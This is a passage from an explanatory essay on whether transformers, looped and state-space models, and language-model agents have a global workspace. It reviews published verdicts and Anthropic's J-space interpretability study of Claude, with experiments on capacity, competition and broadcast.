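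Mamba also lacks a single state that all its parts share. Mamba-2 has 64 layers, each with its own state, and the contents of one state reach other layers only through the residual stream. The state update also involves no competition for access, because it blends new input with old content. A crowded state may blur its contents without choosing between them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers, which keep a key-value cache, so earlier information no longer has to pass through the recurrent states as it does in Mamba.

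### Models that repeat their layers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one without first being converted into a token. Wang and Reid (2026) compared two of these models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn has a core of four layers, which the researchers ran 16 times.

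Ouro's developers trained it so that the state at the end of every loop can be used directly to predict the next token. Wang and Reid gave it a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and found the concept "Italy" inside both the second and third loops, but a linear map fitted from one loop to the other didn't carry the concept across. They conclude that each loop converts its results into a form close to words, from which the next loop rebuilds its own internal version. An edit to a concept had to continue through all the remaining loops, because each loop tended to restore the original.

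Huginn's developers trained only its final output. Its concepts persisted through all 16 repetitions, but an edit took effect only within a window of about two repetitions. The concepts seem to persist because the core receives the original input again at every repetition and keeps recomputing them.

The word-like state at the end of each Ouro loop is as wide as any other state, and there is one at every position, so it isn't a bottleneck. The failure of a linear map shows that the encoding changes between loops, though the concept evidently carries over. Wang and Reid conclude that looped transformers have a global workspace because they could read, steer and remove its contents and observe the effects. Their result supports the idea that a workspace can form in repeated layers, but the loop itself doesn't make one content exclude another.

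### Published verdicts on the architecture

*How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises the best-known objection to a workspace in transformers, which comes from the 2023 report by Butlin, Long and colleagues. The objection is a dilemma about what the modules are. If each module belongs to particular layers, with grammar in layers 5 to 10 and planning in layers 40 to 45, the grammar module never receives what the planning module writes, so there is no global broadcast. If the grammar module is instead spread over layers 5 to 45, its parts communicate through the residual stream, which makes the stream part of the module and leaves no separate workspace.

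The argument works well against treating the whole residual stream as a workspace within one pass, but it is less decisive once the model writes text, because planning can then affect grammar through the next token. The second half of the argument also assumes that we can't divide the stream. If a module used some directions for its internal computation and others to share information with the rest of the network, the shared directions could be distinct from the modules even though both occupied the same 8,192 numbers.

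Simon and Long report that the Perceiver, a related design, does better but still fails on broadcast. It feeds large inputs, such as images, into a much smaller internal array, so it has the narrow stage that a standard transformer lacks. But its input modules don't generally receive anything back. Chalmers says standard language models don't seem to have a workspace, but he thinks a lower-dimensional space connecting several modules looks a lot like one.

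*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (January 2026) scores systems on six markers. To meet the capacity marker, a system must admit only a fixed number of items at each update, keep other items from having comparable influence, and set priorities when overloaded. Transformers without added tools or memory get "weak" for capacity, "partial" for shared availability, parallel modules and coordinated selection, and "absent" for persistence and goal-guided selection. Tools and memory improve some of the other ratings for commercial assistants such as GPT and Claude, but capacity stays at "weak".

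A maximum text length doesn't raise the score, because the marker excludes limits that merely cut off excess text. This rule is sensible because a 4,000-token limit removes whatever falls outside the window, whether or not it matters, and doesn't make the contents inside compete for a place. The ratings rely on published descriptions and assumptions about ordinary transformers, since the companies keep many internal details secret.

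Chandaria and colleagues returned to the objection in September 2026. They begin from much the same facts as the 2023 report: information flows once through the layers, and the system resets between passes, with no persistent integrated state beyond the tokens it has produced. The cache complicates this description, because it lets later positions use earlier internal results directly. They now draw a different conclusion from these facts, that the wiring "does not settle" how a trained model is organised. Their main evidence is the J-space, a small set of internal representations that behave in several ways like workspace contents.

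### Agents built around a language model

Programmers can also add the missing stage outside the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini begin with agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records its observations, beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in one file, the memory stream. When the agent must act, a retrieval function selects entries that are important, recent and relevant, and a language model chooses an action.

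A workspace must limit what enters it, but this system selects only when the language model reads from the memory stream. Every sentence enters the stream, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no bottleneck at entry. They also doubt that the agents have parallel modules, since one file handles perception, belief and planning.

They propose splitting the file into three modules, one for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, connected through a central workspace. To form a belief, the agent sends an observation from perception to the workspace, which can pass it to the belief module. To plan, it combines beliefs and desires in the workspace and sends the result back to be stored. Which 50 sentences may enter in each round depends on how highly the modules rate them and how relevant they are to the current situation. None of this requires retraining the language model, because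 the limit is in the program around it.

This design meets the passage condition, as long as the modules cannot access one another's files. It also meets the exclusion condition at the point of entry. At 20 tokens each, 50 sentences come to 1,000 tokens, or about 17,000 bits, however large the files behind them grow. The list holds far more than one sentence, but a sentence left off it has no effect on the other modules in that round.

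Broadcast is less complete, because perception sends sentences to the workspace but receives none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if we gave a conscious person an extra module that could send information to the workspace but not receive any, the person would surely stay conscious. They conclude that a workspace has to reach "sufficiently many" modules, not all of them. That seems reasonable for one extra sense, but it leaves open how many modules are enough, and this agent has only three.

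*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers* rates the design "strong" on all six markers, including capacity. The rating is for a design that has not been built, so it can't show how well the agent would cope when useful sentences failed to enter the workspace. The same paper gives top marks to CogniPair, a system in which modules for emotion, memory, planning and other functions compete, and the most salient one is broadcast in each cycle. It warns that the designers of such systems set out to imitate global workspace theory, so their success doesn't show that language-model agents naturally need a workspace. Researchers have also built a workspace into pretrained language models themselves, the Global Key-Value Workspace described in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026).

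### What training can add to the wiring

A wiring diagram shows which parts of a model can communicate, but not what they learn to communicate in training. In the illustrative model, a head condenses the 8,192 numbers in a residual stream into a value of 128 numbers. The 64 heads in a layer could each read a different 128 directions in the stream, together covering all 8,192, or they could all learn to read the same 128. If the feed-forward networks also read only those 128, anything written in the other 8,064 directions would have no effect on that layer. The two models would have the same wiring diagram, but the second would have a channel 1/64 as wide.

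Training could also create a contest like the one in the two-unit circuit. A layer can carry out one small step of the contest because it computes a change from the residual stream and adds it back in, as the circuit's equations require. If each layer advanced the contest by half a time unit, with the earlier settings of *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.8, about 11 layers would cut off the input to a candidate 10 per cent weaker than its rival. If the candidate were only 1 per cent weaker, it would take about 26 layers. A model with 60 layers has room for either contest, even though information never flows backwards.

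A contest of this kind would determine the outcome at only one position. To exclude a content from the whole text, the model would also need attention heads that spread the result to later positions and stop them from reading the losing content from the cache. The architecture allows a model to learn this but doesn't require it.

Training can also leave a built-in limit unused, as in one version of He and Wu's small language model, which could answer almost every question without its workspace.

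There is some evidence that training creates structure that the diagram lacks. Chandaria and colleagues cite a study of several families of language models, which found that the middle layers develop a core in which heads jointly carry information that none carries alone. The core is absent before training, and disabling it harms performance disproportionately. This is evidence of integration, but a system could integrate information without having a small capacity. Dehaene and Naccache claim more specifically that Claude's initial architecture has no division between modules and a workspace, but that one appears during training because it is useful for flexible planning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study behind that claim, is more cautious about the architecture and acknowledges that a transformer has no obviously separable input modules.

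## Measurements of competition and capacity inside language models

Training could give a transformer a narrow shared store that its wiring doesn't require, so researchers have to look for one inside trained models. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes their search, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Psychologists usually find out whether a person is conscious of something by asking, so the researchers looked for internal activity that the model could put into words. They then tested whether this activity resembled the contents of a workspace in other ways.

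### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's internal activity disposes it to produce, either immediately or later in the text. It starts with the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a final vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables:

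$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average covers every starting position *t*, every position *t′* from there onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, the table for each layer has about 67 million entries. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its residual stream by the table and then apply the model's own last steps:

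$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *norm* rescales the vector, *W*<sub>U</sub> gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens.

Averaging across texts separates a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score of "fuel" by 4, 3 and 2 in three texts, an average of 3. A push in another direction raises it by 6 in the first text but lowers it by 3 in each of the others, an average of 0. The lens therefore links only the first direction to "fuel".

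Every token has its own direction in each layer. The J-space consists of the vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, normally 25 at most, with positive weights. The definition limits the number of directions because some mixture of all 100,000 could produce almost any vector of 8,192 numbers. To list the J-space's contents at one point in the text, a program searches for the few directions whose weighted sum is closest to the residual stream.

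The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail", for example, is more than one token, so it shows up as "black". The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just match the next token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore treat the layers from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network as the workspace band.

### What depends on the J-space

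A list of words could reflect a computation without affecting it, so the researchers edited the J-space and checked whether the answers changed. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, edits of this kind produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time.

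One experiment split Claude's activity for a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When Claude had to name something it had "thought of", swapping the J-space part for that of another concept put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest was swapped at the same strength.

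Other abilities hardly used the J-space. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. In a more drastic test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a wide range of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

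This supports obligatory passage in the limited form that Baars proposed, where new combinations need the workspace and routine tasks can bypass it. The task also affected what entered the J-space. Numbers appeared there when Claude had to report how long a line of text was, but not when it broke lines at the right width. But none of these results requires the J-space to be small. For example, a large store could also carry "spider" from one step to the next.

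### Mixing two countries

To test for winner-take-all selection, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. They did this by blending the initial vectors for two countries, *A* and *B*:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised *α* from 0 to 1. In each layer they measured how far the model's activity had moved from its response to pure *B* towards its response to pure *A*:

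$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

A blend with 60 per cent of country *A* gives a value near 0.6 if the layer passes on the mixture unchanged, and near 1 if the layer has settled on *A*.

In the early layers, the value changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them as *α* passed a threshold. At the most ambiguous mixture, the values in early layers were around 0.5 in most trials, while those in later layers formed two clusters, one for each country.

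This is what the argument from coherence would predict. The later layers receive one country and can compute its capital or its language, which they couldn't do with a blend of France and China. But the network might settle on one country for reasons unrelated to a small workspace. Activity outside the J-space also split into two clusters, though later and less sharply, and it had clearly settled on one country by the middle of the workspace band.

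A network trained only on whole words might learn to treat a distorted word as the nearest real one. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that as inputs change gradually, the responses of a language model's middle layers stay stable within regions and change sharply at the boundaries between them. Such sharp transitions may therefore be a general property of these networks rather than a result of competition for limited capacity.

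The J-space could still be responsible if it settled first and then caused the rest of the network to settle, which is consistent with the order of events. Researchers could test this by holding the J-space at its ambiguous value and checking whether the remaining activity still settles.

The two clusters also have a different cause from those in human experiments. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulations, the same stimulus had different effects because background activity varied. A language model computes essentially the same activity each time it reads the same input, so the clusters come from differences between the sentences and between the pairs of countries.

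Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind in the first draft of their commentary, because the study hadn't yet shown all-or-none entry. They proposed varying the strength of a single stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. If ignition occurs, earlier activity should rise steadily with contrast, while J-space activity should switch on at a threshold. At the threshold, the J-space should respond fully on some runs and hardly at all on others.

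The country experiment addresses only part of this question. Its two weights always add up to one, so the model always receives a full-strength word and only has to determine which word it is. The proposed test would show whether weak content stays out of the J-space even when nothing competes with it.

### Counting what the J-space holds

The researchers measured capacity in two ways. In the first, a program rebuilt the residual stream from token directions, adding directions until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The typical number of directions was close to zero in the early layers and about 25 throughout the workspace band. Together, these directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random directions could explain.

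The 10 per cent figure shows that most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, but it doesn't measure how many contents the J-space can hold. A thousand faint contents could account for the same share of the variance as one strong one.

The figure of 25 is also hard to convert into a number of contents. Butlin and colleagues point out in their commentary that "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" can each have a token, so one concept may count several times, which would make the estimate too high. A concept such as "sheepdog" may have no token of its own and might not count at all, which would make the estimate too low.

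The second measurement used lists of 80 words. At each comma, the researchers counted how many words from the list were among the lens's top 25.

| What they counted at one position | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Active token directions in one layer | about 25 |
| Unrelated list words, in any layer of the band | about 6 |
| Unrelated list words, in a single layer | 1 or 2 |
| List words from one category, in any layer of the band | nearly all 80 |

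The number of unrelated words present stayed at about six however long the list became, and older words dropped out. The method didn't force this limit. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, 14 of them within the band, so a list word could have appeared in 14 × 25 = 350 places.

Related words behaved very differently. When the model had read only "shark", the words "whale", "fish" and "ocean" already ranked near the top. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read the first few. It can't have been remembering words it hadn't read, so Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space was representing the category through its members.

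The same answer follows from Baars's remark that each part of a stadium scene helps to predict the rest. "Shark" makes "whale" more likely, so the animals can count as one content, while unrelated words can't. Dehaene and Naccache also conclude that the J-space holds only a few coherent ideas. The difference between one or two words in a layer and six across the band resembles their distinction between the human workspace and working memory.

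Consistency can't explain the limit on unrelated words, because "violin" doesn't contradict "river". Cross-talk might, if several unrelated words interfere when they share the same 8,192 numbers. But the model may also not have needed to keep more of them. It only had to read the list, and its attention heads could go back to earlier words when needed. The model may therefore be able to hold more unrelated words than it kept. To find the maximum, researchers would need a task that the model can do only if it has many unrelated contents available at a single position.

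### How a new category replaces an old one

In a list of eight animals followed by eight colours, the first colour removed most of the animals from the top of the readout. Longer lists with four blocks of 20 words showed the same pattern. Each category appeared at the start of its block, remained until the end, and disappeared within a few words of the next category's arrival. Individual words stayed near the top long after the model had read them if the category didn't change, so the change of category cleared the old words, not the passage of time.

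This is the study's best evidence that one content can displace another, but the process differs from human competition. In the attentional blink and in the circuit with two mutually suppressing units, the content that gets in first tends to keep others out, whereas in the J-space new content displaces the old almost at once. That is closer to the Blums' tournament, where the previous winner has no advantage in the next draw, or to a display that shows the latest topic.

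The fast turnover makes sense in a transformer, which computes a new residual stream for each token. A brain has to keep its current content active or lose it, but a language model can drop content and retrieve it later, so it has less need to protect that content from interruption.

Measuring displacement by rank is also a problem, because a list of 25 words has only 25 places. Animals could drop off the list because colours had risen above them, even if the animals' own activity hadn't changed. To show that colours suppress animals, researchers would have to measure the strength of the animal directions before and after the switch, and compare any drop with how fast those directions fade when nothing replaces them.

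### Two mental tasks at once

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing for interference. If the J-space is a scarce resource, a model that has to hold two concepts at once should have trouble with one of them, as people do when two tasks need the same central stage of processing.

In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude copied out a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while it had to concentrate on two other things, either citrus fruits and farm animals or citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2. The researchers took the copied tokens where one of the two contents was in the lens's top ten and counted how often the other was there too. For comparison, they calculated how often the two would have coincided if each had appeared as it did in a prompt of its own.

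| Contents | Both present at the same token | Expected from separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts, fruits and farm animals, had almost no effect on each other. Words for both alternated in the ranking at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". A concept and a calculation, however, appeared together less than a third as often as expected. Fruit words occupied "ook", and the answer to the sum appeared two tokens later, at "on".

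Taking turns in this way reduced performance fairly little. The answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 95 per cent of trials when the sum was the only extra task and in 72 per cent when Claude also had to concentrate on a concept, and the decline for the concept was smaller.

The result counts against the simplest form of the prediction, since two concepts can share a position without interfering. It fits a cross-talk explanation better. Two concepts that the model only has to keep available needn't use the same pathways, but a calculation has to pass intermediate results through several layers, where other contents could disturb them. Musslick and Cohen's account of human multitasking also predicts that interference depends on which pathways two tasks share, not just on the number of tasks.

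Here too, the ranking may exaggerate the exclusion. A calculation might add enough words of its own, such as "nine", "seven", "equals" and "answer", to fill most of the ten places. The experiment also didn't require a choice between incompatible actions, so it doesn't show that the J-space settles such conflicts. Dehaene and Naccache conclude from the moderate loss that the system has a limited capacity, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

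### Several steps in one pass

The third reason for a small workspace was that it lets modules work through a problem in order. The researchers looked for ordered steps in another model, Claude Opus 4.5, as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. In the lens's ranking, 21 reached the top about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. They found the same order when they altered the model's activity at different depths.

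The steps follow one another through the layers, much as successive broadcasts would, but the model didn't need to clear the J-space between steps. All three numbers rose in the ranking together through the early part of the workspace band and separated only later. The sequence therefore depends on which number is strongest at each stage, which fits the weaker requirement that one content have priority.

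Removing J-space contents harmed Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on a standard set of school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written working holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

### Heads that spread J-space contents

A workspace also has to make its contents widely available. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, gives as its main example a single edit that replaced "France" with "China" and changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each question, the edit would have changed one answer at most.

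The full results are more uneven. Of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the right new answer at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The swaps mostly failed where the original word had been weak in the J-space. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens doesn't find the directions it uses for them.

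The researchers also looked for components that favour J-space contents. In the workspace band, the feed-forward networks amplified token directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers also searched for attention heads that spread these contents between positions. They scored each head on how strongly it passed on a token direction and whether the output was still recognisable as the same token, and called the top-scoring 1 per cent of heads in the band "broadcast heads". A model with 60 layers and 64 heads per layer would have about 20 of them.

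They then switched these heads off, and compared the effect with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers:

- In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, against 86 per cent with random heads off.
- The model's likeliest next token changed at 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent.
- When the researchers planted a concept in the J-space while Claude read a message, and later asked what had been planted, it named the concept in 9 per cent of trials instead of 54 per cent. Switching off random heads didn't reduce the rate.

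The last result is the clearest, because a small group of attention heads strongly affected whether information planted at one position could influence a report at another. Ordinary text prediction barely changed, so the damage was fairly specific.

Butlin and colleagues find this evidence inconclusive. The scores are averages, so the heads might carry only some parts of the J-space, or carry it imprecisely. They add that the lens picks out directions by their influence on later tokens, so it isn't surprising if they also have an unusually wide influence inside the network. The comparison with random directions doesn't remove this worry, because random directions were not chosen for their influence.

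Even if the heads broadcast the whole J-space, they don't make it small. They give later positions access to what earlier positions held, which is the opposite of excluding contents.

### A limit at each position

The figures of six words or 25 directions apply to a single position in the text. Every position has its own J-space contents, and the model can process all the positions of a prompt in parallel. It therefore has many small stores rather than one small store shared by the whole text.

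When the model writes, however, it computes one new position at a time, so only one J-space is changing. That J-space holds few items, but attention heads can still retrieve earlier results from the key-value cache. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with human working memory, which holds little and fades within seconds. They write that the language model's workspace is limited at each position, "but its access to the past is not".

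A limit of this kind could still help the layers at one position work on one topic and reduce cross-talk between the contents there. But it wouldn't force the whole model to give up one content to keep another, because a word that has left the current J-space may still be available a few tokens back. So the strongest version of the argument for a single shared content, in which the whole system commits to one thing at a time, doesn't apply to a transformer reading a prompt.

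The J-space may still help carry information across a gap. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting an experiment in which people and animals learn to link two events separated by a second or two, which seems to require awareness. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents made Claude worse at supplying the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. If further tests confirm this, the J-space is useful even though the model has unlimited access to earlier text, perhaps because the model still needs it to find or use the earlier word.

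### A set, a stream or a workspace

These findings are compatible with several kinds of internal organisation. Butlin and colleagues distinguish between a privileged set of accessible representations, a unified stream and a full workspace. In a full workspace, the stream also links specialised modules, has a limited capacity and broadcasts its contents to all the modules.

They think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They also see signs of a stream, but aren't yet convinced. These signs include the small number of active directions, the influence of one reasoning step on the next, and the broadcast heads. To show a full workspace, the study would also need to identify modules. A language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary in complexity and in how much they overlap, and then it isn't clear what broadcasting to all of them would mean.

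The two-task experiment only partly supports the idea of a stream. A calculation may displace a concept from the positions the calculation occupies, but two concepts can appear together at close to the expected rate. The experiment therefore shows no sign of a resource that all contents compete for.

Gurnee and colleagues show that the same information enters the J-space for one task and stays out for another, but they haven't found the mechanism that selects what enters. We therefore can't tell whether candidates inhibit each other, attention heads fetch whatever the task needs, or each circuit writes to the J-space regardless of the others. All three could produce a short list of active words, but only the first involves competition like that in the neuronal theory.

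Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from whatever store the model actually uses, which they call the W-space. The lens may capture only part of the W-space. If so, the W-space could hold more than the J-space measurements suggest, and its contents could compete in ways that a list of single tokens doesn't show.

### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, tried the method with two junior colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They built the lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000. Nanda reports that the central findings held up. He finds the evidence for an internal store of intermediate results compelling, but isn't convinced of all the more detailed claims about its structure.

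Swapping token directions had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to think about something had a moderate effect on the J-space. The workspace layers were less distinct than in Claude and looked like two or three overlapping bands. Tests with unspoken intermediate words succeeded for translation and spelling mistakes but failed for poetry and arithmetic.

On questions with two factual steps, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. The intermediate swap might therefore work by directly making a related answer more likely, as "France" might make "Paris" more likely, without any second step of reasoning. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect at earlier layers than the answer swap, which counts against that explanation. Nanda suspects that the questions for Qwen were too easy, and that the failures with poetry and arithmetic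 may reflect mistakes in the replication or a less capable model.

The experiments Nanda lists cover reports, instructions, layers and intermediate steps, but not the word lists, the displacement of one category by another or the competition between two tasks. The replication is therefore better evidence that a store exists than that it is small.
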